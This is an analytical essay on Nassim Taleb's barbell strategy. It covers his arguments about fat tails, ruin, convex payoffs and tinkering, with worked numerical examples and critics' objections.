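# Nassim Taleb's barbell strategy as a general rule for acting under uncertainty

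## What the barbell strategy is

The barbell strategy is a rule for acting under uncertainty. Someone who follows it combines extreme caution with extreme boldness and avoids everything in between. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, an essayist on probability and former options trader, proposed the strategy in *The Black Swan* (2007) and broadened it in *Antifragile* (2012). The name comes from the weightlifter's bar, which carries its weight at both ends.

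The simplest example is financial, and Taleb uses it in chapter 11 of *Antifragile*. Someone with 100 puts 90 in cash and 10 in the riskiest securities available. The investor knows in advance that the most they can lose is 10. If the bets together return twenty times the stake, the total comes to 290. The 90 is the safe end, the 10 is the risky end, and the amount that survives the worst outcome is the floor. For the loss to be limited in this way, cash has to keep its value, and Taleb assumes protection from inflation. The bets must also be unable to lose more than their stake, which is true of buying an option but not of selling short.

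### Black Swans, fat tails and fragility

Taleb wants this arrangement because of events he calls Black Swans. In *On the Plumage of Birds*, the prologue of *The Black Swan*, he gives them three attributes: nothing in the past pointed convincingly to the event, its effect is extreme, and people afterwards explain it in ways that make it look predictable. Black Swans can make fortunes as well as destroy them, and his examples include the market crash of 1987 and the spread of the internet. Whether an event counts as one depends on the observer. In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, Taleb (2020) gives the example of a turkey's slaughter, which is a Black Swan for the turkey but not for the butcher. The barbell serves the aim, stated in a footnote to the prologue, of being robust to harmful Black Swans and exposed to beneficial ones.

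Such events matter far more in some domains than in others. The book's *Glossary* defines Mediocristan as the province where no single observation can meaningfully affect the total, and Extremistan as the province where one conceivably can. Height belongs to Mediocristan and wealth to Extremistan. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* illustrates the difference with two people picked at random. If their heights add up to 4.1 metres, which is very unlikely, the most probable split is 2.05 metres each. If their combined wealth is $36 million, the most probable split is about $35,999,000 and $1,000.

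Heights follow a bell curve. The probability of a value more than three standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) above the average is 0.00135, and the probability of two such values in a row is about 1.8 in a million. The probability of a single value more than six standard deviations above the average is about one in a billion, more than 1,800 times smaller. So a very large total in Mediocristan nearly always comes from several fairly unusual observations. Wealth follows a distribution with fat tails, meaning that rare, extreme outcomes account for much of the total, and a very large total is more likely to come from a single enormous observation.

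Taleb insists that fat tails make extreme events more consequential without making them common. As the tails fatten, the share of observations within one standard deviation of the average rises from 68 percent on the bell curve to between 75 and 95 percent in distributions that resemble financial markets. Most days are quieter than the bell curve would predict, and a few days determine the result. In *How Things Gain from Disorder* (2013), a talk at Stanford, Taleb showed the daily price changes of an options portfolio over 57 years. One day accounted for between 80 and 99 percent of the lifetime variation, depending on the position.

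The rest of the vocabulary describes how a thing responds to shocks. In the same talk, Taleb explained it with parcels. A sender writes "fragile" on a parcel of teacups because rough treatment can only harm them, and writes nothing on a parcel of something robust because rough treatment makes no difference. Taleb argued that the true opposite of a fragile parcel would be one marked "please mishandle", whose contents improve with every knock, though people take "robust" to be the opposite. He calls this property antifragility. His website, Fooled by Randomness, gives a quick test, which is whether a thing has more upside than downside from random events. *Working With Convex Responses* (Taleb and West, 2022) defines antifragility as a local property, meaning that it holds only over some range of exposure, as when exercise strengthens a muscle but a heavy enough load tears it.

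### The statement of 2007

In chapter 13 of *The Black Swan*, Taleb extends a method he had used as a trader to decisions in general. If people know that they make prediction errors and accept that most risk measures are flawed, he advises them to be "as hyperconservative and hyperaggressive as you can be" instead of mildly one or the other. He suggests putting 85 to 90 percent of one's money into the safest instruments available, such as Treasury bills, the short-term debt of the United States government. The remaining 10 to 15 percent goes into extremely speculative bets with as much leverage as possible, such as options, and preferably into portfolios like those of venture capitalists, who fund many young companies at once. Taleb wanted as many of these small bets as possible, to raise the odds that one would benefit from a favourable Black Swan.

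Taleb grants that the two ends average out to medium risk, but the barbell puts a fixed limit on the loss without limiting the gain. The *Glossary* has a separate entry, the "Apelles-style strategy", for pursuing lucky accidents alone, and its definition of the barbell adds the protection of assets "from all sources of uncertainty". In another entry, Taleb warns against likening the speculative bets to lottery tickets, because a lottery prize has a ceiling known in advance and the bets he has in mind do not.

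Taleb then describes a second strategy, which he calls equivalent, in which the investor holds a speculative portfolio and insures it, if possible, against losses of more than about 15 percent. *Tail Risk Constraints and Maximum Entropy* (Geman, Geman and Taleb, 2014) likewise treats allocation and insurance as two ways to set a hard limit on losses. But the two strategies may have only that limit in common. Suppose one investor puts 85 in Treasury bills and 15 in bets, while another puts all 100 in bets and insures the portfolio against falling below 85. Ignoring the premium, neither can lose more than 15. If the bets double in value, however, the first investor has 115 and the second has 200, less the premium. The payoffs match only if the first investor's bets are suitable call options, which give the right to buy an asset at a set price. Cash plus the options is then worth the same as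 the asset plus insurance against its fall, by a standard identity of option pricing called put–call parity.

The insured version also depends on the insurer's ability to pay. *Mathematical Definition, Mapping, and Detection of (Anti)Fragility* (Taleb and Douady, 2012) compares an insured house to a barbell portfolio on the assumption that the insurer adds no risk of its own. That is a big assumption by Taleb's own standards, since he argues in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* that insurance can only work in Mediocristan. Treasury bills also depend on a government's ability to pay, though that dependence is probably much weaker.

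### What *Antifragile* changed

By the time of *Antifragile* (2012), Taleb was using the percentages as an illustration. In that book, a barbell is any combination of two extremes kept separate, with nothing in the middle, and the extremes need not be equal in size. Taleb also extends the term from portfolios to conduct, since a person can play safe in some areas of life and take many small risks in others. He applies this idea to careers and to the Roman philosopher Seneca. In his larger theory, the barbell is a way to become antifragile, by first removing the possibility of extreme harm and then staying open to good surprises.

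Geman and colleagues formally define a barbell as a portfolio that puts a fraction *w*, between 0 and 1, in maximally conservative assets and the remaining 1 − *w* in assets with maximal or at least high risk. If 80 percent is in the numéraire, the asset in which the investor counts wealth, the probability of losing more than 20 percent is zero under every possible model of returns. The investor can be sure of this without estimating the odds for the risky assets, and Taleb thinks nobody can trust such estimates.

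A floor makes a portfolio robust, but not necessarily antifragile. Taleb and Douady measure fragility by how much the expected shortfall below some threshold grows when bad outcomes become more widely spread. For the portfolio with 80 percent in the numéraire and a threshold at 80 percent of its present value, the shortfall does not grow at all, because the portfolio cannot fall below the threshold. They therefore list barbells as examples of robustness. Their definition of antifragility also requires gains to respond strongly enough when good outcomes become more widely spread. So the claim in *Antifragile* that a barbell brings antifragility holds only if the risky end is well chosen. Putting ten percent in bets with small, capped prizes would leave the floor intact but add very little above it.

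Taleb stretches the definition further when he writes that anything which removes the risk of ruin, meaning a loss from which there is no recovery, leads to a barbell. He cites the investor Ray Dalio's rule that the probability of the unacceptable must be nil. Taken literally, Taleb's broader definition is too wide, because it includes strategies that don't combine two separate extremes. A person who holds only cash has removed the risk of ruin, at least if the cash keeps its value, but owns nothing risky. A person who holds ordinary shares and insurance against large losses has also removed it, but is in the middle that Taleb says to avoid.

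The most consequential change is in a footnote. Taleb writes there that people regard insurance on a house as a necessity but judge the barbell by its investment return, which misses the point because the barbell is "insurance of survival". Econlib's *From the London Times* (2008) had already judged it by its return, arguing that most people who follow the approach will lose money. Typically, it said, the speculative tenth goes to nothing and the safe part earns less than 10 percent, while a lucky few turn out to have bought Google before it went public. The arithmetic is right for a year in which every bet fails. Of every 100 invested, the safe 90 would have to earn 11.1 percent to make up for the lost 10. At 4 percent it grows to 93.6, a loss of 6.4 overall.

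How much this matters depends on which version of the rule is being tested. In 2007 Taleb recommended the barbell partly as a way to benefit from favourable Black Swans, and a long record of bets whose gains never covered their losses would be strong evidence against that version. To challenge the claim that the barbell ensures survival, a critic would instead have to show that the protection itself fails, for instance because inflation erodes the cash or because ruin comes from something outside the portfolio.

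Still, the footnote's defense applies only to the safe end of the strategy, because only that end insures anything. The 10 percent in speculative bets does nothing for survival, and an investor who cared only about survival would keep it in cash too. The case for the risky end has to rest on its expected return, over however long a period, so Econlib's question is a fair one to ask about it. The question may apply to the safe end as well, since householders compare premiums when they buy insurance.

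### Other barbells and near relations

Taleb's barbell differs from the bond traders' strategy of the same name, which combines short and long maturities with no intermediate ones. Its counterpart, the bullet, holds only intermediate maturities. The short bonds in a barbell soon fall due, and the trader can reinvest the money at the new rate, which helps when interest rates are rising. The two barbells have little in common beyond the empty middle. Long bonds lose value when rates rise, so part of the bond trader's portfolio has no guaranteed minimum value before they mature. An ordinary bond also pays only its interest and principal, so it cannot provide the open-ended gain that Taleb wants.

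The barbell also differs from ordinary diversification. Someone who divides 100 equally among twenty moderately risky assets relies on losses occurring separately, so that gains in other assets can offset each one. This works in Mediocristan, but Taleb points out that under fat tails, ruin is more likely to come from one extreme event than from a series of bad episodes. If that event hits all twenty assets at once, splitting the money among them gives no protection. Taleb does spread money within the risky end, but he does so to get more chances at one very large gain, and the total at stake stays at 10 however many bets the investor makes.

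A balanced portfolio is harder to distinguish from a barbell, because it too can mix a safe asset with risky ones. Standard portfolio theory holds that every investor can reach the right mix by combining a riskless asset with one suitable risky portfolio. Geman and colleagues acknowledge the likeness and trace the idea of building a portfolio from two categories of risk back at least to the economist John Hicks in 1939. But portfolio theory seeks the smallest variance at a given expected return, and they want the exact opposite in the risky portion, because variance counts an unexpectedly large gain as risk in the same way as an unexpectedly large loss. Every part of the usual balanced fund, with perhaps 60 percent in shares and 40 percent in bonds, may also be able to fall in value. Its manager has to estimate the worst plausible loss from past returns and the correlations between them,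 whereas the owner of a barbell knows it from the size of the risky stake.

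## Why Taleb rejects medium risk

Taleb's case against the middle begins with a question. In chapter 13 of *The Black Swan*, he considers people who put their money in "medium risk" investments and asks, "how do you know it is medium risk?" He thinks they cannot know, and his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Where tails are fat, rare large losses do most of the damage.
2. Nobody can estimate the probabilities of such losses well.
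3. The label "medium risk" depends on those estimates.
4. Some losses amount to ruin, which nobody can undo.
5. So people should cap the possible loss by the way they arrange their holdings, without relying on an estimate of how likely it is.

The claim about fat tails is easiest to accept in finance. In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, Taleb reports that none of 40,000 securities appeared to have thin tails. The other steps in the argument are more open to dispute, and so is whether the conclusion rules out medium risk.

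### Estimating rare losses

Estimating the probability of a rare loss is circular, a problem Taleb's *Glossary* calls the statistical regress argument. An analyst needs data to find out which probability distribution applies, but needs to know the distribution to judge whether there are enough data. A few observations are enough if the distribution is a bell curve, but if it has fat tails, even a long record may not contain the loss that matters most.

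The collapse of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management in 1998 illustrates the problem. According to Taleb, at least two partners called the loss a "10 sigma" event, or one ten standard deviations from the average. Such an event has a probability of about one in 10²³ on a bell curve, but one in 203 on a fat-tailed distribution of the same scale (a Student t distribution with a tail exponent of 2). Taleb then applies Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. If this fat-tailed distribution is the only alternative, someone who was 99.9999 percent sure of the bell curve before the loss should afterwards give it a probability of about 2 in 10¹⁵. The partners therefore had more reason to doubt their model than to blame bad luck.

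Much smaller mistakes also matter. Suppose an analyst believes that an investment's annual returns follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 15 percent. The table compares this belief with two cases in which it is wrong. In the first, the true standard deviation is 25 percent. In the second, the standard deviation is still 15 percent, but returns follow a Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, which has fatter tails.

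| Assumption | Loss over 45% in a year | Loss over 75% in a year | At least one loss over 45% in 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, deviation 15% | 0.13% | 0.00003% | 5% |
| Normal, deviation 25% | 3.6% | 0.13% | 77% |
| Student t, deviation 15% | 0.7% | 0.16% | 24% |
| 90/10 barbell | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column assumes that the years are independent and that the barbell's owner restores the 90/10 split each year. Raising the standard deviation by two-thirds makes a loss of over 45 percent about 27 times as likely. Changing the shape of the distribution has a smaller effect on the chance of losing over 45 percent, but it makes a loss of over 75 percent more than 5,000 times as likely. The barbell's owner can lose at most 10 percent in a year under any of these assumptions, provided the safe end holds its value.

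Errors in the standard deviation do not cancel out either. If it is equally likely to be 10 or 20 percent, the average is still 15 percent, but the chance of losing over 45 percent is 0.61 percent, about four and a half times what it would be if the standard deviation were known to be 15 percent. The higher value adds far more to the probability than the lower one takes away. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* describes this effect as the convexity of tail probabilities to the scale of the distribution.

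The book also offers as evidence a chart by Raphael Douady, which plots hedge funds' Sharpe ratios (return above the safe rate, divided by standard deviation) before the 2008 crisis against their losses during it. A high ratio is supposed to indicate good performance for the risk taken. In this sample, the ratio did not predict how funds performed in the crisis, and Taleb thinks that a high ratio, if anything, weakly predicted failure.

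Still, "incomputable" is probably too strong. Taleb himself fits fat-tailed distributions to data and derives averages from them, and the *Glossary* has an entry for "Gray Swans", extreme events that people can partly take into account but can't calculate precisely. Even the wide range in the table is informative, since a loss of over 45 percent in any given year is unlikely under all three assumptions. Whether such a rough estimate is good enough depends on what the loss would do to the person bearing it.

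### Ruin and repetition

Taleb uses a casino to explain ruin. If a hundred people gamble and the 28th goes bust, the 29th can still play, and the casino can calculate its expected profit from the average across all hundred. If one person gambles for a hundred days and goes bust on day 28, they can't play on day 29. An average across many people can therefore mislead someone who faces the outcomes in sequence. A small risk of ruin also becomes large when repeated, so Taleb would judge a risk by how much it shortens a person's life expectancy if they keep taking it.

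*The Precautionary Principle* (2014), which Taleb wrote with colleagues, accepts ordinary cost-benefit analysis when harm is local and recoverable. For ruin that is systemic and irreversible, its rule is "avoid at all costs". One investor's bankruptcy doesn't fit neatly into either category, because it may be irreversible for the investor but is hardly systemic. The paper's absolute rule therefore gives only limited support to a rule for private portfolios.

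A loss of 45 percent would not ruin every investor. An investor without debts would need a gain of about 82 percent to recover, which is difficult but possible given enough time. An investor who had borrowed an amount equal to their own money would lose 90 percent of that money, and the lender might force a sale before any recovery. In *Antifragile*, Taleb warns that people who put all their money into medium-risk investments could lose everything if they have misjudged the risks. This argument is most convincing when the investor has borrowed or will need the money soon. A broad share fund held without debt would lose everything only if nearly every company in it failed, and Treasury bills might also lose much of their value in a collapse that severe.

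The barbell limits the loss for only one round of bets. If every bet fails for seven years and the owner moves money from the safe end each year to restore the 90/10 split, less than 48 of the original 100 remains, before interest. To keep the original floor of 90, the owner must stop after the first loss or pay for new bets out of income.

The Kelly criterion, which the physicist John Kelly published in 1956, also avoids ruin, but without excluding medium risk. It sets each stake as a proportion of current wealth, so the stakes shrink after losses. Taleb approves of it and says that a person can obtain the average return over time only with a policy compatible with it. But Geman and colleagues point out that Kelly's method requires a firm worst case and fairly precise knowledge of the expected return. Anyone who doubts they can know these things has a reason to prefer a fixed cap.

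### The Great Asymmetry

Taleb draws a broader rule from this, which he calls the "Great Asymmetry". In *The Black Swan*, he writes that "the probabilities of very rare events are not computable", but that the effect of an event on us is much easier to work out. A decision should therefore depend more on consequences, which a person can know, than on probabilities. For example, someone living near a fault line cannot predict when the next large earthquake will come, but can find out whether their house would survive it.

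*Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* puts the point mathematically. Let *X* be an uncertain quantity, such as a share price, and *F(X)* its effect on a particular person. People have little control over *X* but some control over *F(X)*, for instance through the contracts they sign. In Taleb's example, a trader receives 1 minus the square of the market's move each day, with moves measured in standard deviations. Over seven days with moves of 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0, the trader makes 2. Over seven days with six moves of 0 and one of 5, the trader loses 18. The average move is about 0.71 in both weeks, so limiting the loss from a large move would have protected the trader, while correctly forecasting the average would not.

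Taleb objects to the common practice of calling this kind of reasoning Pascal's wager. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager*, the wager is Blaise Pascal's argument for believing in God, or at least for taking steps to believe. It holds that an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss, however small the probability of the reward, as long as it is above zero. In *The Black Swan*, Taleb calls the argument theologically flawed because it assumes a God who would not punish false belief, but he keeps the idea of looking at payoffs when probabilities are unknown. UnHerd quotes a later criticism, that "belief cannot be a free option", since what one gives up should match what one receives. A barbell has a real cost, which its owner fixes in advance, and it does not depend on an infinite reward.

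The separation is not complete. Someone who ignored probabilities altogether would have to guard against every catastrophe they could imagine, an endless task. Taleb doesn't go that far in practice, since he treats Treasury bills as safe, which assumes that the United States government is very unlikely to default.

Consequences can also be hard to foresee. In Edge's *Real Life Is Not a Casino*, Taleb tells of a friend who bet on the crash of 1987 but still went bust in it, because he "did not know it would go that far". The rule works best when the position itself limits the damage, as when a buyer of options can lose only what they paid.

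### The maximum-entropy argument

Geman and colleagues give the case for capping losses a mathematical form. They start from the limits that banks and traders already place on large losses. Let *X* be a portfolio's return over some period. Two constraints describe its left tail, where the large losses lie:

P(*X* ≤ *K*) = ε

E(*X* | *X* ≤ *K*) = ν₋

The first constraint sets ε, the probability of a return at or below a threshold *K*. The second sets ν₋, the average return in those bad cases. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance of a return of −10 percent or worse, and the average return in those cases is −13 percent.

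If returns are normal, these choices settle everything else, because a normal distribution has only two free quantities, its mean μ and its standard deviation σ. The worst 5 percent of results begin 1.645 standard deviations below the mean, and their average lies 2.063 standard deviations below it. So:

μ − 1.645σ = −10

μ − 2.063σ = −13

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 0.418σ = 3, so the standard deviation is about 7.2 percent and the mean about 1.8 percent. A manager who has accepted the loss limits can no longer choose the expected return or the variance, the quantities used in portfolio theory. Tightening the average tail loss from 13 to 12 percent would lower the mean to about −2.1 percent. With this threshold and probability, the mean is positive only if the average tail loss is more than about 12.5 percent.

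The paper then drops the assumption of normally distributed returns. It keeps the limits on losses and otherwise assumes as little as possible, by choosing the distribution with the greatest entropy, a measure of how unpredictable an outcome is. The loss limits alone do not determine this distribution, because the remaining 95 percent of the probability could spread over an ever wider range of gains. The simplest additional constraint is to fix the overall mean.

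The result is two exponential curves that meet at the threshold, falling steeply towards larger losses and more slowly towards larger gains. With the numbers above and the mean still at 1.8 percent, the chance of a gain over 30 percent is about 4 percent, compared with roughly one in 23,000 under the normal distribution. The chance of any loss also rises, from 40 to 57 percent. If the average tail loss moves closer to the threshold, the curve on the loss side narrows to a spike at the threshold. The portfolio then has a hard limit on losses and great uncertainty above it, which is the paper's version of a barbell. Constraining the average logarithm of returns instead of the mean gives the gains a fat tail.

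Geman and colleagues conclude that a barbell portfolio is "the optimal solution", but it is optimal only in that it has the greatest entropy. They use entropy to represent ignorance about returns, and an investor gains nothing from ignorance as such. Their method doesn't show that the return will be positive, because the mean is an input. If they had set it at −2 percent, they would have obtained the same general shape for a portfolio that loses money on average. The mathematics doesn't produce a 90/10 split either, since the investor or a regulator has to choose the loss limit first.

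The lopsided shape of the returns may not last, either. In the paper's model, the sum of independent returns over many periods approaches a normal distribution if the gains are exponential. If the gains are fat-tailed, the sum approaches it slowly, or never if the tail is fat enough. An investor who repeats the strategy for decades would therefore keep the lopsided shape only if the risky end offers extreme gains.

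### The same floor with ordinary shares

Even if all Taleb's premises are true, they support only a cap on the total loss. Someone with 90 percent of their money in cash and 10 percent in an ordinary share fund can lose at most 10 percent, the same as if they had put that 10 percent into speculative bets. They don't need to know whether the fund's risk is medium, because they have already allowed for losing all of it. Taleb's objection is therefore strong against putting everything into medium-risk investments, especially with borrowed money, but weak against a small holding.

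An investor following standard portfolio theory, in the form that dates back to the economist James Tobin in 1958, could choose this portfolio of cash and shares. In this theory, cautious and bold investors hold the same risky fund, but cautious investors hold less of it, so a very cautious investor might well keep 90 percent in the riskless asset.

Geman and colleagues object that the standard way of choosing the fund requires correlations between assets, which are too unstable to measure precisely. They may be right about the correlations, but when the fund is only a tenth of the portfolio, a bad estimate can do only limited harm. The floor that protects an investor who makes Taleb's speculative bets therefore also protects one who follows the standard method.

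### Whether any asset is safe

The floor on losses is only as reliable as the safe assets, and no asset is safe against everything. Treasury bills are safe in dollar terms, but they would be little help if the dollar collapsed or a government seized the savings of a group it was persecuting. They are also little use to someone who is ill and cannot tell good medical advice from bad. Land, practical skills and friends in other countries protect against some dangers that bills do not. A person with 90 percent of their wealth in a single "safe" asset is very exposed to whatever might destroy it.

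When this objection came up on the forum LessWrong, timotheos patten replied that the barbell does not depend on finding something completely safe. In this view, it deals with our inability to estimate the real risk of supposedly medium-risk investments. Investments whose prices barely move also tempt people to borrow heavily to earn much from them, and a small error about their risk can then be disastrous. This is a fair account of Taleb's motive, but the guarantee that one cannot lose more than 10 percent still holds only if the safe end keeps its value.

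Another reply is that the same disasters would hit any portfolio, so they give no reason to prefer a balanced fund to a barbell. That seems right for confiscation but less right for inflation, because shares and land may keep some of their value when cash does not. If prices rise by 10 percent in a year and cash earns nothing, a cash floor of 90 buys only what 81.8 bought a year earlier.

Taleb's wording is more careful than the objection suggests. In *The Black Swan* he asks only for "as safe a class of instruments as you can manage to find", and in *Antifragile* he requires protection from inflation. Jeff Holman, then a senior risk officer at a large hedge fund, made the objection in a 2013 review of *Antifragile*. In *Four Points Beginner Risk Managers Should Learn from Jeff Holman's Mistakes*, Taleb (2014) compared the objection to denying that land is safer than the sea because there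 might be an earthquake. He argued that finance cannot do without a numéraire, which he described in practice as a basket of goods or assets whose variations do not affect the investor's welfare.

This answers the objection that the idea of a safe asset is incoherent, but the investor still has to find an asset whose value keeps up with the prices of what they will need to buy.

When a contract caps an investor's losses, there is a real danger that the insurer cannot pay. *Dynamical Diagnosis and Solutions for Resilient Natural and Social Systems* (2012) describes investors who bought credit default swaps, which insure against default, as the American housing bubble grew. They were right about housing, but had not considered that the insurer AIG might fail. AIG had insured so much of this risk that its capital could not cover the losses, and the United States government rescued it in September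 2008. An investor who relies on Treasury bills instead, but worries about the dollar, could divide the safe end among inflation-linked bonds, foreign deposits and other assets likely to fail for different reasons. Because the prices of these assets change relative to one another, the floor would again be partly an estimate, though probably a better one than an estimate of a balanced fund's worst year.

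## How small bets can gain from uncertainty

The safe end of a barbell limits the loss but earns little, so any large gain has to come from the risky end. Taleb expects such gains because the risky bets have convex payoffs, which gain more from a favourable change than they lose from an equal unfavourable one.

### Convexity and options

Suppose someone can keep the result of a trial if it is good and ignore it if it is bad. If the result is *x*, they receive max(*x*, 0). They receive 0.5 on average when *x* is equally likely to be +1 or −1, and 1 on average when *x* is equally likely to be +2 or −2, although the average result is 0 in both cases.

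Taleb (2012), in *Understanding Is a Poor Substitute for Convexity (Antifragility)*, explains this with Jensen's inequality, which the Danish mathematician Johan Jensen published in 1906. For a convex payoff *F* and an uncertain quantity *X*:

E[*F*(*X*)] ≥ *F*(E[*X*])

In words, the average payoff is at least as large as the payoff from the average result. Taleb calls the difference between these two payoffs the "convexity bias". In the example, it doubles from 0.5 to 1 when the spread of results doubles, and in this sense a convex position gains from uncertainty.

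The inequality leaves out the cost of each trial, and a convex bet can still be a bad one if that cost is too high. At 0.75 per trial, the person loses 0.25 on average when the results are +1 and −1, and gains 0.25 when they are +2 and −2.

Financial options have this shape because the owner has the right, but not the obligation, to trade at a set price. A review of *Antifragile* on the blog Astral Codex Ten gives the example of paying $1 for the right to buy oil at $10. If oil is equally likely to end at $12 or $8, the owner either makes $1 or loses $1, and breaks even on average. If the possible prices are instead $15 and $5, the owner either makes $4 or loses the same $1.

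The seller of an option can make the same calculation, and Taleb accepts that the prices of financial options tend to prevent undue profits. When someone at his Stanford talk asked who would sell people all these options, Taleb answered that in trial and error, nobody has to. His example was the Greek philosopher Thales, who in Aristotle's story put down small deposits for the use of olive presses and made a fortune when the harvest was good. Aristotle credited Thales' reading of the stars, while Taleb credits the deposits, which limited the possible loss. Taleb said that a wrong guess would have cost Thales nothing, but Thales would have lost the deposits, and their size determines how often he could have tried again.

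Convexity also explains how a barbell can be antifragile. Taleb and Douady classify payoffs by their two tails, and they call a payoff antifragile if it has a thin tail of losses and a fat tail of gains. A barbell's cash keeps the tail of losses thin, and its convex bets provide the fat tail of gains. Options alone would not be enough, because a person who put everything into them could lose it all if they expired worthless.

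In chapter 13 of *The Black Swan*, Taleb calls the barbell a "convex" combination. In mathematics, a convex combination is just a weighted average, so the barbell's payoff is convex only if the bets have convex payoffs. For example, someone with 90 in cash and 10 in ordinary shares holds a convex combination, but they gain 2 if the shares rise by 20 percent and lose 2 if the shares fall by 20 percent.

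### Tinkering

Taleb's main case outside finance is tinkering, or trial and error in which each failure does little harm and people keep what works. He argues that technological progress depends on errors being small and gains being large. Luck alone can't explain it, because chance by definition brings no lasting gain, and neither can trial and error alone, because some errors are disastrous, such as those that crash planes. A cook who adds a spice to hummus keeps the new recipe if it tastes better, and otherwise loses only some hummus. According to Taleb, the researchers who found the first antimicrobial drugs worked in much the same way. Gerhard Domagk, for example, tried out dyes without much understanding of the biology.

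Taleb's rules for research follow from this. He would make each trial as cheap as possible and divide the budget equally among as many trials as he could, since one trial in a thousand may bring half the gains and nobody knows which. He also claims that a large stake in one trial has a lower expected return than many small stakes. That is wrong for financial bets that pay in proportion to the stake. One bet of 10 with a 1 percent chance of success has the same expected return as a hundred independent bets of 0.1 with the same chance each. The hundred bets do, however, offer a 63 percent chance of at least one success.

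The claim can be right in research, because a discovery's value doesn't depend on what it cost. A laboratory with a budget of 100 should therefore prefer a hundred trials costing 1 each to one trial costing 100, if each cheap trial is as likely to succeed as the expensive one. Often, though, cheap trials are less likely to succeed. A member of the Stanford audience pointed out that an average American drug costs about a billion dollars to develop. Taleb replied that the industry's successes came from the combined trials of many firms. That may be true, but it doesn't make the trials cheap for any one firm.

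Another rule is to make short commitments and review them often. Taleb writes that five one-year options in sequence are "vastly more valuable" than a single five-year option. Under the standard pricing formula, ignoring interest, the value of an option to buy at today's price grows roughly with the square root of its length. Five one-year options, each reset to the current price, are therefore worth about 2.2 times as much as one five-year option, and in a market they would cost proportionally more. A company that reviews its projects every year may get the extra choices for much less, unless stopping a project halfway is expensive.

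Taleb also claims that convexity is more useful than knowledge. In his computer simulation, a searcher who has a convex payoff but no idea where to look does far better than one who knows where to go but has no convexity. But this result depends on not letting the expert discard failures. If each attempt yields +1 or −1, and a discarded failure counts as 0, a tinkerer who succeeds half the time and discards failures averages 0.5. An expert who succeeds 70 percent of the time but must accept every result averages 0.4. If the expert can discard failures too, the average rises to 0.7.

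Real researchers can usually do both, and Taleb agreed at Stanford that discovery often mixes knowledge with luck. He mentioned the bacterium that causes stomach ulcers, which two researchers found after leaving material in the laboratory over a holiday. The timing was lucky, but they didn't have the material there by luck.

Taleb goes further and argues that, outside physics, technology rarely comes from science. Astral Codex Ten quotes some of his evidence from *Antifragile*: engineers developed jet engines before physicists could explain them, and only about three of 46 drugs with significant sales had anything to do with federal funding. The drug figure is weak evidence because it concerns who paid for the research, and a private company can build on published science it didn't fund.

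A search for cancer drugs in plants, which Taleb also cites, is a better test. Over twenty years, researchers screened more than 144,000 extracts from about 15,000 species, and none became an approved drug. Other researchers found an important group of plant-derived cancer drugs, the vinca alkaloids, by chance in the late 1950s. Taleb presents the screening as a failure of directed research, but testing extracts to see which ones work looks a lot like Domagk's trials of dyes on a much larger scale, so it is at least as much a failure of tinkering. It suggests that many trials are of little use when researchers are looking in the wrong place.

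### Businesses with good and bad surprises

In *The Black Swan*, Taleb sorts businesses by whether they are exposed to good or bad surprises. Film, some publishing and venture capital are exposed to good ones. A publisher loses little on a book that fails, and occasionally one sells millions of copies. Banking and catastrophe insurance are exposed to bad surprises. A bank can at best get a loan back with interest, and at worst gets nothing back. Technology companies are extremely exposed to good surprises. Taleb said at Stanford that between 50 and 400 of about 12,000 listed companies made up half the total value, depending on the year.

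Whether a business is convex depends on whose payoff is considered. A venture capital fund can back dozens of companies, but Taleb points out that one entrepreneur can't make 20 attempts in a lifetime. Society gains from entrepreneurs as a group, although most of them fail. A film studio that spends its entire budget on one production also gives up most of the advantage of making many small bets. Bankers can have a convex payoff even when their bank does not, because they collect bonuses in good years and keep them when the loans go bad.

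### A worked barbell

A barbell's return depends on the odds and size of the payoffs. Suppose an investor with 100 puts 90 in cash at 3 percent interest and splits the other 10 into 100 independent bets of 0.1 each. Each bet has a 1 percent chance of success and otherwise pays nothing. After a year the cash has grown to 92.7, while an investor with everything in cash has 103.

| Payoff of a successful bet | Expected total | Total if every bet fails | Chance of ending with more than 103 |
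|---|---|---|---|
| 50 times the stake | 97.7 | 92.7 | 8% |
| 103 times the stake | 103.0 | 92.7 | 26% |
| 150 times the stake | 107.7 | 92.7 | 63% |

The barbell matches cash on average only if a success pays 103 times the stake. In all three cases, there is a 37 percent chance that every bet fails in a given year. The investor can bear one such year because the floor limits the loss, but an investor who restored the 90/10 split each year would lose 53 percent of the original 100 after ten such years in a row. The probability of such a run is about one in 23,000 if the bets are independent, but much higher if they all depend on the same boom or the same crash.

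The investor also has to know the odds. If the true chance of success is 0.5 percent instead of 1 percent, a payoff of 150 times the stake gives an expected total of 100.2, which is worse than cash. The investor would not discover the mistake quickly, because the probability of a year without any success is 37 percent if the chance is 1 percent and 61 percent if it is 0.5 percent. Taleb's argument that nobody can estimate rare losses well therefore applies equally to rare gains, and the investor still has to judge whether the bets are worth their price.

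### The lottery-ticket objection

Critics have long compared Taleb's small bets to lottery tickets, which offer a large gain for a small stake but lose money on average. Economists call the tendency to overpay for such chances the long-shot bias. Taleb replies that his bets have no known upper limit on their payoff, and that the bias belongs to artificial games, in which people design the odds. He also argues that banks have done badly by betting against rare events, so betting on such events should be a better business.

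A bet with no upper limit on its prize is harder to value, and it can still cost too much. Even a bet with a capped prize can be a bargain, as the last row of the table shows. Astral Codex Ten makes the related objection that Taleb's case requires people to consistently underprice antifragility, in jobs as well as in markets, and that *Antifragile* may not address this assumption.

Ilmanen (2012), in *Do Financial Markets Reward Buying or Selling Insurance and Lottery Tickets?*, reviewed the evidence from financial markets and reached the opposite conclusion. Investors like protection against disaster and the chance of a windfall, and tend to overpay for both. Buyers of catastrophe insurance and speculative, lottery-like investments have earned poor long-run returns, while sellers have earned good ones.

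In a comment on the article, Taleb (2013) objected that Ilmanen had left out the crash of 1987. A far-out-of-the-money option, which pays only after an extreme move, loses a little value each day and nearly always expires worthless. But Taleb calculated that an option 12 standard deviations away would return 5,000 times its daily loss if such a move came. That would cover about 20 years of daily losses, so a few decades without a crash can't show that selling these options is safe.

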